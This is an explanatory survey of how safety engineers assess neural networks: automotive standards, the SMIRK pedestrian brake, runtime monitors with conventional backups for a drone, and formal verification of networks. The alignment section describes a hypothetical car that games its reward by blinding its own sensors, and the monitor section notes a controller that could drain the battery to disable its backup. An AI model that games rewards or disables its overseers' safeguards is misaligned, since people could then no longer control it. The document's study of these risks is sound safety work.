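# Machine learning safety surveys from dependable-systems and autonomous-vehicle engineering

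## Safety-critical engineering and why neural networks strain it

A safety-critical system, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's controls or a railway's signals, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers in these industries have spent decades working out how to show that such a system is safe enough before anyone depends on it, and the authorities that approve cars and aircraft expect this evidence. The established methods fit neural networks badly because a network learns its behaviour from examples, and no engineer writes that behaviour down. Car makers still use neural networks because no conventional program recognises pedestrians in camera images nearly as well.

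Since about 2018, engineers have published surveys of this problem. They want to know what evidence would let an authority approve a system with a learned component. Surveys of AI alignment are a separate body of work about whether a capable model pursues what people want. Researchers in both fields write about "safety", and sometimes about the same failures, but the engineers start from terms and working habits that may be unfamiliar to outsiders.

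### The vocabulary, with a pedestrian detector as the example

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car when somebody steps into the road, in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the complete safety argument for the system's learned part. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, one neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian, and a second checks whether the image resembles the training data. The system then applies a few hand-written rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, and brakes as hard as it can if the combined confidence is high enough.

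A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm. In a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two kinds for SMIRK. It may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the network misclassifies as a person. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, also rate how well the driver could still control the situation. A missed pedestrian is very likely to die if the car does not stop, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking is somewhat less deadly, but the driver cannot counteract it. An oversensitive detector is therefore also unsafe, and the designers have to limit both kinds of error.

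The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept theirs very small: single-lane asphalt roads in open country, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, upright and moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h. This excludes a person lying in the road and any pedestrian at night. The safety argument doesn't cover these cases, so the driver or another part of the car has to handle them.

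*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, for example that a detector finds pedestrians as often as the requirements demand. *Validation* means checking that the specified system is the one its users need, which should include asking whether the detector must recognize a person lying in the road. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in a footnote to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that machine-learning researchers use "validation" to mean the repeated evaluation of a model during training, by the team that trains it, to adjust the training. A model can pass that kind of validation without anyone having asked what its users need.

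*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. *Certification* is an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets its requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition in which a third party gives that assurance in writing. SMIRK has plenty of assurance but no certification, and its developers warn that it should never be used in a real vehicle.

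*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines *dependability*, the broadest term, as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". It covers availability, reliability, integrity, maintainability and safety, where safety means the absence of catastrophic consequences. A car that never starts is therefore safe but not dependable. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses "dependability" much more narrowly, for a model's ability to keep its prediction errors low in use, and reserves "safety" for the whole system.

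### How engineers assure conventional software

Engineers picture safety-critical development as a V. They work down the left arm, turning hazards into safety goals, safety goals into requirements on functions and then on hardware and software, and the software requirements into an architecture and small units of code. At each step down, they verify that the more detailed description satisfies the one above it. They then work up the right arm, testing the units separately, then together, then the whole system. ISO 26262 grades hazards by risk from A to D, with D requiring the most demanding methods. Every requirement inherits the grade of the hazard it addresses.

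Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 such methods, from naming conventions to integration tests, in Part 6 of the standard, which deals with software. They all rest on the principle that if people develop software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from its failures is acceptable. Confidence comes from how people made and checked the code rather than from measuring how often it fails.

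SMIRK is a small example of this downward flow of requirements. Its top requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues derive two requirements from this. The "if" requires the system to identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and the "only if" requires it to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. They also set performance targets for the detector. It must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres (at 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds) and miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It must also locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second.

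In a conventional project, the chain continues into the code, and engineers follow it in both directions. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, they trace forward to find parts of the design that no code implements, and backward to find code that the design didn't call for. The backward check matters for safety because the extra code may do something that nobody analysed.

Test coverage addresses code that was written for a valid reason but has never run under test. For the most critical aviation software, the guidance requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the method. Suppose a program brakes when an object is close *and* it is a pedestrian *and* the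 camera works. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with every condition true, and three with a single condition false. If making one condition false in these tests doesn't change the outcome, the code or the requirement is wrong.

### What changes when the behaviour is learned

The V model relies on engineers being able to specify each component completely. Taking up a point by Spanfelner and colleagues, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) doubt in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that anyone can do this for perception, where a specification would have to define categories such as "pedestrian". People seem to recognise such categories partly by rule and partly by likeness to examples.

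Partial rules do exist. Write $F$ for the function from a camera image $I$ to "yes" or "no", and read $I \models C$ as "the image satisfies condition $C$". A sufficient condition and a necessary condition are then

$$I \models C_{\text{suf}} \Rightarrow F(I) = \text{yes}, \qquad F(I) = \text{yes} \Rightarrow I \models C_{\text{nec}}.$$

Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian is a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected. It doesn't cover a person in a wheelchair. Their necessary condition is a height under eight feet, which holds only with high likelihood, since a tall man with a child on his shoulders can exceed it; the limit was nine feet in the 2017 paper. They also use invariants, which are changes $g$ to the image that must not affect the answer, so that $F(g(I)) = F(I)$ for every $I$. An example is moving the scene one pixel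 to the right. Each of these rules covers an unlimited number of images, which makes it valuable for assurance in a way that a finite list of examples is not. However, the first rule uses the words "leg" and "torso", and a leg is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a task they can fully specify, such as "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which a programmer can implement with radar, lidar and signal processing. Salay and Czarnecki would forbid machine learning wherever a task can be specified and programmed this way. Detecting obstacles is enough if a car only has to avoid people, because it can treat every obstacle alike. But if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to identify which of them is a person.

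Where learning is unavoidable, the training set serves as part of the specification, but it is a poor substitute for written requirements. SMIRK's requirements cover every type of pedestrian in its design domain, but its development data contain three human figures from the simulator's catalogue, all adults. The only child appears in the data that Borg and colleagues set aside for final verification, so the network has to generalise to children without having trained on one. That is a sensible test design, but it also shows how much of the requirements a training set can leave out.

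Neural networks also weaken traceability. Borg and colleagues keep a traceability matrix, but it links requirements only to rules about data. For example, the requirement for 50-centimetre accuracy leads to a rule that the box drawn around each pedestrian in an image be no more than 10% larger than necessary. No weight in the network traces back to a requirement, and according to Salay and colleagues, a slightly different training set can rearrange the network's internal structure arbitrarily. Engineers therefore cannot catch functions nobody asked for by tracing each part of the network back to a requirement. Mohseni and colleagues describe the result as a mismatch between what the designers wanted and what the model learned. Code coverage also becomes less informative, because the program that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, and a single image can exercise nearly all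 of it.

Then there is the residual error rate. A conventional program may contain bugs, but its engineers aim at correctness. With a trained model they expect a certain share of wrong answers from the start and have to design around them. SMIRK's makers therefore add a requirement on sequences: in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one. This is stricter than it looks. Suppose the detector missed 7% of pedestrians in each image, independently from one image to the next. The share of five-image runs with at most one miss would be

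$$0.93^5 + 5 \times 0.07 \times 0.93^4 \approx 0.96,$$

which falls short. To reach 99% the miss rate would have to drop to about 3.3%. Independence is also a generous assumption, because consecutive images look alike and a pose that defeats the network once will probably defeat it again. If misses came only in complete runs, 7% of runs would fail outright.

Salay and colleagues note that any estimate of the error rate, however careful, carries only a statistical guarantee. They add that dangerous situations are often rare in the data, so a good average can hide bad performance in those situations. At the higher risk grades, they think it unlikely that more or better training data alone could lower the error rate enough. They want fault tolerance around the network, such as a second recogniser with a different model and different training data, so that disagreement between the two serves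 as a warning.

Finally, a learned system can fail when nothing in it is broken. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from the standards literature in which a detector ignores a skateboarder because the skateboarder moves faster than the walkers in the training data. The camera works, the code has no bug, and the network does what it learned to do. Avižienis and colleagues' 2004 account of service failure allows for this, since it includes failures that occur because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. ISO 26262, however, ties its definition of a hazard to malfunction. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called SOTIF, deals with risk from insufficient specification or performance. Engineers who apply it test against known hazardous scenarios and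 then search for unknown ones.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Mohseni and colleagues, citing Salay and colleagues, report that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models. The original finding covers only techniques for single units of code, which make up 34 of the 75 techniques that Salay and colleagues counted in the 2011 edition of Part 6 (the later report has 83). They sorted those 34 by whether each works unchanged on a trained model, needs adapting or makes no sense for one. About 40% of the 34 fell into the last group, which is some 14 techniques, or less than a fifth of the 75.

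The base is narrow because Salay and colleagues assumed that engineers would use learning only inside individual units and would program the architecture connecting them. A network trained to steer directly from raw sensor data has no separate units, and they recommended that the standard not encourage such designs.

The percentage also doesn't measure lost safety. One of the inapplicable techniques is the rule against using a variable name twice. A neural network has no variable names, so being unable to apply the rule doesn't make it more dangerous. Salay and colleagues reach the same conclusion and propose that the standard prescribe the intent of each technique instead of its details. For this rule, the intent is clarity for the human reader.

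Salay and Czarnecki's later calculation is more informative, because it separates the causes. For each risk grade $a$ they compute

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)},$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ remains usable and 0 if not, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Then they average over the four grades. If a component has no specification but people can read its implementation, the score is 0.50 for verification methods and 0.52 for testing methods. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, testing keeps 0.97 and verification falls to 0.26. A tester has to know the right answer but need not look inside; a reviewer who walks through the design has to do both. The two scores treat the obstacles one at a time, and a pedestrian detector usually presents both.

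The standards have changed slowly since then. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) replaced the edition that Salay and colleagues analysed, and ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024. DIN, the German standards body, lists a further revision of Part 6 as a working draft begun in October 2024. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected the new edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and to appear no earlier than 2027.

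For now, a separate document addresses the gap: ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which supplements ISO 26262 and SOTIF without replacing them. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates it the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks among the standards it compares, but concludes that even together these standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of deep networks.

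### Alignment and the engineering surveys

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers who survey it ask whether capable models do this, and how anyone could tell if they did not. Safety engineers know of the problem, but mostly indirectly. Mohseni and colleagues cite a survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that lists alignment as one of four research problems, alongside robustness, monitoring and external safety. In 2017, Salay and colleagues described a hypothetical car trained with rewards and penalties. It avoids the penalty for driving too close to other vehicles by exploiting weaknesses in its own sensors so that it cannot register the distance. An alignment researcher would call this a textbook case, but Salay and colleagues classified it as a fault in the reward function, which the existing rules of ISO 26262 already cover.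 ISO/PAS 8800 defines "value alignment" as behaviour in line with human values and with people's intent for the system, but *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports only a few short sections on it.

Four surveys cover most of the engineering side. Ashmore, Mohseni and Tambon each wrote one with colleagues. The earliest, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), holds that a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it and somebody can explain what it does.

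| Survey | Year | Authors' institutions | Papers covered | Organising idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2018 | Liverpool, Oxford, Lancaster, Queen's Belfast; UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | 202 | Trustworthiness is certification plus explanation |
| Ashmore and colleagues | 2019 | York; UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Two decades of research | Evidence for each of four stages of development |
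| Mohseni and colleagues | 2021 | NVIDIA; University of Texas at Austin | About 300 | Machine-learning techniques sorted by engineering safety strategy |
| Tambon and colleagues | 2021 | Polytechnique Montréal; Laval | 217 | Six research topics that bear on certification |

All four surveys describe the field before 2022. Tambon and colleagues stopped collecting papers in September 2020, and they report that no method existed at that time for certifying a system with a learned component.

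## Is safety a property of the model or of the whole system?

If nobody can certify a learned component, engineers can try to make the component itself trustworthy (safe AI) or design the rest of the system so that the component's failures do no serious harm (safe use). Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, recommend safe use wherever the design allows it. Alignment research mostly aims at safe AI, since it tries to change what the model will do.

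Engineers usually treat safety as a property of a system in its surroundings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can use. In the factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the best safeguard may be a switch that disables the robot's autonomy before they start work. The US Federal Aviation Administration applies the same principle when it certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024).

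McDermid and colleagues distinguish "downstream" safety, which is assessment in context, from "upstream" safety, which is the work of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, before they know how customers will use it. From a downstream point of view, such tests cannot determine the risk, because a model that acts autonomously might be looking for signs of cancer or doing harm. Engineers still care about component quality. Bloomfield and Rushby compare good software practice to good metal, which regulators expect everywhere but which doesn't show that a particular aircraft is safe.

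### The dependability argument

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, have made the fullest case for safe use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report they revised in June 2025, argue in four steps:

1. Testing alone cannot give the very high confidence that critical systems need.
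2. Engineers must therefore understand a critical component thoroughly, including how it works and the environment in which it operates.
3. Nobody can understand a learned component that well, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and its inner workings are opaque.
4. A system should therefore rely on learned components as little as possible. Engineers should surround them with simpler components that they can assure by conventional methods.

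The surrounding components, called *guards*, check the learned component's behaviour while the system runs and step in if it breaks a safety rule. *Defence in depth* means having several such layers, so that no single failure leads to an accident. Engineers had already used very similar methods to put commercial software of uncertain quality into critical systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which claims assurance for the AI itself based on careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. In their report, they treat the two as ends of a spectrum and welcome work on both. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) are blunter in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a two-page position paper from October, where they write that "we should stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI".

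### A learned controller with a monitor and a backup

One of the report's examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. AI flies it, a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if necessary. Winther and Fredriksen describe the same design for an industrial plant, where a monitor checks a learned controller and the plant's old control logic serves as backup.

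Suppose the aircraft is a drone that can stop and hover. The safe states are all positions inside the fence, but the monitor cannot wait until the drone reaches the edge. A drone flying at the fence at 20 metres per second from one metre away will cross it whatever the backup does. Engineers therefore work out a smaller set, the *safe envelope* $E$, which contains every state from which the backup can still stop in time. If the drone is $d$ metres from the fence, flying straight at it at speed $v$, and the backup can brake at a rate $b$, then

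$$E = \left\{(d,v) : d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}\right\}.$$

The monitor checks the drone's state several times a second. Let $\tau$ be the time from one check until the backup could be in full control if the next check fails. The learned controller may carry on only if the drone will still be in $E$ after that time, even if the controller accelerates towards the fence as hard as the motors allow, at a rate $a$. If the position sensor can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ metres, the rule for the measured distance is

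$$d_{\text{measured}} - \varepsilon \;\ge\; v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

The proof of safety has two cases. If the drone passes the check, it is certain to remain in the envelope until the backup can next take control. If it fails, the backup takes over while the drone is still inside the envelope and stops it before the fence. The proof's only assumption about the learned controller is the limit on acceleration, which the motors impose. It therefore holds even if the network is badly trained or continues to learn in flight, an advantage that Winther and Fredriksen emphasise.

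With $v = 20$ m/s, $b = 5$ m/s², $a = 4$ m/s², $\tau = 0.5$ s and $\varepsilon = 3$ m, the backup takes over about 62 metres from the fence. If $\tau$ rises to 2 s, the distance grows to about 129 metres. On a small site, the learned controller would then hardly ever fly at that speed.

The design works only if engineers know which states are safe, have a sensor they can trust to report the current state, and know that the system changes slowly enough for the backup to act. Even well-written conventional software can fail if a sensor is bad. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the crashes on requirements that failed to deal with that hazard.

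Winther and Fredriksen add that neither the learned controller nor the monitor should be able to disable the backup. For example, the learned controller could drain the drone's battery and leave the backup with no power for braking, so the monitor has to check the battery as well.

The monitor also limits what the AI can achieve. A skilled controller might safely fly toward the fence and turn at the last moment, but the monitor would step in anyway. Winther and Fredriksen prefer designs that already have a separate safety system, as nuclear plants do. The monitor then only has to keep the AI from triggering that system too often, and a mistake leads to downtime rather than deaths.

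### How well the premises hold

The claim about testing is the most secure of the four. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it would take around 115,000 years of failure-free testing to show that a system is as reliable as airliners must be. But the claim applies only where failures must be extremely rare. They accept that statistical testing may be enough where failures have milder consequences, provided that the tests represent the conditions of use, but the usual AI benchmarks don't.

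Demanding thorough understanding has worked well in aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements; the accidents came from wrong or missing requirements. The established methods are therefore limited, because a guard can meet its specification and still protect against the wrong thing. Engineers also don't insist on understanding every part of a system. They accept human pilots, whose brains are opaque too, although they have long experience of how pilots fail and can design around it.

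The third premise, that learned components cannot be understood, is the most likely to become outdated. The June report calls the necessary understanding infeasible at present. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but the report judges this well short of what assurance requires. By October, Bloomfield and Rushby were calling the alignment of opaque models "intractable", mainly because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects, so further training will always miss some. That is a good reason to doubt that training alone can make a model dependable, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever understand one well enough.

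The last step, surrounding the AI with simpler components, requires a guard that can detect the hazard. The drone's guard needs only a position and a speed. A self-driving car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians, which usually only machine learning can provide. If the guard uses the car's own picture of the road, it inherits every mistake in it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A perfect check on the car's planned path would not have helped, because the path was clear in the car's picture of the road.

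One solution is to give the guard simple sensors of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think that engineers could strongly assure a radar-based emergency brake for a domain as narrow as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Such a brake will sometimes act when it shouldn't, and braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. It also covers only part of the danger. The June report cites a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. SMIRK, the pedestrian brake from the previous section, would not count as a conventionally assured guard because it relies on a neural network to recognise people.

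Nuclear plants deal with crude safeguards by adding layers. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same for cars. Suppose the main AI sees a cardboard box ahead and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would register an obstacle at the last moment and stop the car violently. A middle layer, with its own simpler AI perception, could have noticed an unidentified object earlier and changed lanes. The June report compares eight arrangements, of which these are the most instructive:

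| Arrangement | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|
| AI perceives and acts alone | No assurance |
| A conventional guard checks the AI's actions, using the AI's picture of the surroundings | Cannot be assured, because the picture may be wrong |
| A conventional backup has its own simple sensors | Can be assured, but may act too often and too harshly |
| The same backup, plus a guard that uses a second, differently built AI perception system | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |
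| Several backups, each for one narrow situation, with an assured detector to choose between them | The most attractive, with fewer false alarms and gentler interventions |

The middle layer doesn't have to guarantee safety, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't claim that it does. Two perception systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. No feasible amount of testing can establish independence, and some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving taxi, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

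### Agents without a small envelope

Alignment researchers can reply that the systems they worry about have nothing like a fence. Many are built on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. An agent built on one may write programs, send messages and use other software for a user, and it meets none of the conditions that made the drone's guard possible.

Nobody can list a general-purpose language model's safe states, because the same output may be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it and why. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that rewrites a text. A guard that checks only the text cannot distinguish a user improving their English from one disguising plagiarism. No simple sensor can detect the user's purpose either, so a guard would need another learned model to interpret the situation. The timing of harm is also a problem. A program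 written by the model can do damage as soon as it runs, while a persuasive falsehood may do damage months later, through people who believed it. Neither case has an obvious safe fallback, as a drone does when it can hover in place.

Partial safeguards exist. If an agent writes code to a formal specification, a conventional tool may be able to prove the code correct, however the agent produced it. A company can also narrow the task. For example, a medical assistant has no reason to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its designers can block them. These measures protect particular uses of a model but don't establish what the same model will do in other uses.

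Developers also build safeguards into the models themselves, but Bloomfield and Rushby give these little weight. A built-in safeguard relies on the same interpretation of the situation as the model it is meant to check, so one error can make both fail. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers borrow the engineering concept of a common-mode failure, in which several components fail in the same way at the same time. Five filters based on the same model may therefore provide little more protection than one.

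Engineers answer that if a system can't be guarded, it shouldn't be used where failure is critical. This rule is workable in a chemical plant or on an oil platform because an identifiable company decides what to install and has to justify it. In *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, told companies that its rules on risk management and protective barriers also cover AI. Even there, it had found examples of companies managing AI risks poorly.

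The rule is much weaker for a general-purpose model that anyone can use. People connect such models to their email, code and finances without anyone deciding that the use is critical. A model can also cause serious harm while working as its user wants. For example, someone could use a model to attack a power station even if the model is kept out of the station's controls. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this kind of harm when they list help with biological weapons and cyberattacks among the hazards.

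Bloomfield and Rushby's position is least settled on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. In the June report, they conclude that guarding such AI is infeasible, so they turn to ways of aligning its goals with human ones. In the October paper, they tell developers to stop trying to align models, and they look for protection outside the system, in a society that can resist and recover. They treat such AI as remote in both documents, but the difficulty doesn't depend on when it arrives. Where no guard is possible, their approach offers no engineering substitute for alignment, only the advice not to rely on the system and to prepare for its failures.

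### Should AI safety be a branch of safety engineering?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against an "Engineering Conception", on which research counts as AI safety only if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. They also reject a definition limited to future catastrophes. They prefer a broader definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI.

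Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's typical research has in common and whether it would help to reduce harm. They think the Engineering Conception does badly on both counts. It leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license large models. They argue that if funders and governments adopted it, they would neglect useful research and ignore some relevant experts merely because of those experts' methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are especially concerned about harms from autonomous agents, which they say have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

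That last claim is too strong. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat an AI system with goals contrary to human interests as a hazard like any other, for which designers must write safety requirements. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves count research on unintended goals in trained systems as hazard identification. Engineers can therefore describe the danger in their own terms, but they lack a proven way to control it when the system has no safe envelope.

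The rest of the argument is compatible with most of what Bloomfield and Rushby say. One can accept their claims about where a designer should place trust without making engineering methods a condition of entry to the field. But the argument conflicts with their call to stop trying to align models. A good guard may make alignment unnecessary for a drone or a chemical plant, but dropping alignment research for general-purpose agents would give up one of the few available approaches before anything has replaced it.

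A broad definition of safety also has drawbacks. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how "safety" has expanded to include matters such as mental wellbeing. They find both benefits and drawbacks for policy, industry and research, and do not say whether the change is progress. One likely drawback is that safety claims become less precise. When an engineer calls a braking system safe, colleagues can ask which hazards the claim covers, on which roads, and how often the system may fail. A developer who calls a general-purpose model safe may mean that it avoids offensive language, protects private data or will not help to build a weapon, and each of these needs its own evidence.

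## What can be proved about a neural network

Huang and colleagues define trust as "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". Certification takes place before a product is in use, while explanation continues for as long as people use it, through the user manual and, if something goes wrong, an investigator's report. For certification, Huang and colleagues rely on testing and verification, of which only verification offers mathematical proof.

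A proof needs an exact claim. Huang and colleagues start from a definition of error as disagreement with a person. Write $f_j(x)$ for the score that the network gives to label $j$ on input $x$, and $\mathcal{H}_j(x)$ for the score that a human judge would give. The network is in error on $x$ if the two top-scoring labels differ:

$$\arg\max_j f_j(x) \neq \arg\max_j \mathcal{H}_j(x).$$

Nobody can ask a person to label every possible image, so researchers assume that two almost identical images show the same thing. If a tiny change to an image alters the network's label but wouldn't alter a person's, the changed image is called an *adversarial example*, even if no adversary made the change. In one of the survey's examples, changing a single pixel makes a network classify a green traffic light as red.

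### Four properties and how they connect

The claims that verifiers check concern a region of inputs, usually all those within a distance $d$ of a given input $x_0$:

$$\eta = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le d\}.$$

Researchers call this region a ball. The most common distance is $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single input value, so in an image every pixel may change by up to $d$ at once. Huang and colleagues define four properties on such a region.

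*Local robustness* means that one label $l$ has the top score everywhere in the region $\eta$, so $f_l(x) \ge f_j(x)$ for every $x$ in $\eta$ and every other label $j$.

*Output reachability* concerns the exact set of outputs that the region can produce, $\text{Reach}(f,\eta) = \{f(x) : x \in \eta\}$.

The *interval property* concerns a simpler set that contains all those outputs and perhaps others. The set must be convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. For a single output, it is a range of numbers.

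The *Lipschitz property* limits how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant, written $\text{Lips}$, is the smallest number for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \;\le\; \text{Lips}\cdot\|x-x'\|_p$$

holds for every pair of points $x$ and $x'$ in the region.

Knowing one property often yields another. No input in the ball is further than $d$ from the centre, so no output can differ from $f(x_0)$ by more than $\text{Lips}\cdot d$. This gives an interval:

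$$[\,f(x_0)-\text{Lips}\cdot d,\;\; f(x_0)+\text{Lips}\cdot d\,].$$

An interval proves robustness if label $l$ has the top score at every point in it, because the interval contains every real output. If another label has the top score in part of the interval, the network may still be robust, because it may never produce the outputs in that part. Only the exact reachable set always determines whether the network is robust.

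### A small network by hand

Huang and colleagues give an example of a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

Take the ball of radius 0.05 around the point $(0.05, 0.95)$, so that $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.1 and $x_2$ between 0.9 and 1. The sums in the first hidden layer then have these ranges:

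$$4x_1+x_2 \in [0.9,\,1.4], \qquad -2x_2 \in [-2,\,-1.8], \qquad -x_1+x_2 \in [0.8,\,1].$$

The middle neuron is always off and the other two are always on. Call the three outputs $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, with $v_2 = 0$. One neuron in the next layer computes $u = 3v_1 + 6v_2 - 5v_3$, which reduces to $3v_1 - 5v_3$. Interval arithmetic combines the extremes of the two ranges:

$$u \in [\,3(0.9)-5(1),\;\; 3(1.4)-5(0.8)\,] = [-2.3,\;0.2].$$

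This evidence doesn't rule out the neuron switching on. But substituting the formulas for $v_1$ and $v_3$ gives $u = 17x_1 - 2x_2$, which lies between $-2$ and $-0.1$, so the neuron is off for every input in the ball.

The interval is too wide because it combines values of $v_1$ and $v_3$ that cannot occur together. A value of 0.2 would require $v_1 = 1.4$, which occurs only when $x_2 = 1$, and $v_3 = 0.8$, which occurs only when $x_2 = 0.9$. Interval arithmetic keeps the range of each variable but does not record that both depend on the same input.

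An exact Lipschitz constant gives a better bound here. The function $17x_1 - 2x_2$ equals $-1.05$ at the centre and has Lipschitz constant $17 + 2 = 19$. Since $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$, the resulting interval is again $[-2, -0.1]$. However, finding the exact constant of a large network is hard. Multiplying the largest possible amplification in each layer, here 5 and 14, takes little computation but gives an estimate of 70. The resulting interval, $[-4.55, 2.45]$, is worse than the one from interval arithmetic.

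Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, so it may fail to prove a property that the network has.

### What each method guarantees

Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by the kind of guarantee they give.

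Some methods give an exact answer. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. Engineers give it the network, the input region and the negation of the property they want to prove. To prove that the neuron above stays off, they would ask for an input in the ball with $17x_1 - 2x_2 > 0$. Because $x_2$ is at least 0.9, $x_1$ would have to exceed $1.8/17 \approx 0.106$, which is outside the ball, so no solution exists and the property is proved. Any solution would be a counterexample that engineers could inspect.

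Mixed-integer programming is also exact. It represents each ReLU with a variable $t$ that can only be 0 or 1. For a neuron with sum $u$ and output $z$, and a very large constant $M$, the conditions are

$$z \ge u, \quad z \ge 0, \quad z \le u + Mt, \quad z \le M(1-t).$$

Setting $t=0$ forces $z = u$ (on), and $t=1$ forces $z = 0$ (off). A solver can then maximize $u$ and would return $-0.1$. Six hidden neurons allow $2^6 = 64$ on-off patterns, but quickly computed bounds can eliminate most of them in advance. In the example, interval arithmetic determines the state of every neuron except $u$, which leaves two patterns to check. Practical tools rely heavily on combining such bounds with a solver.

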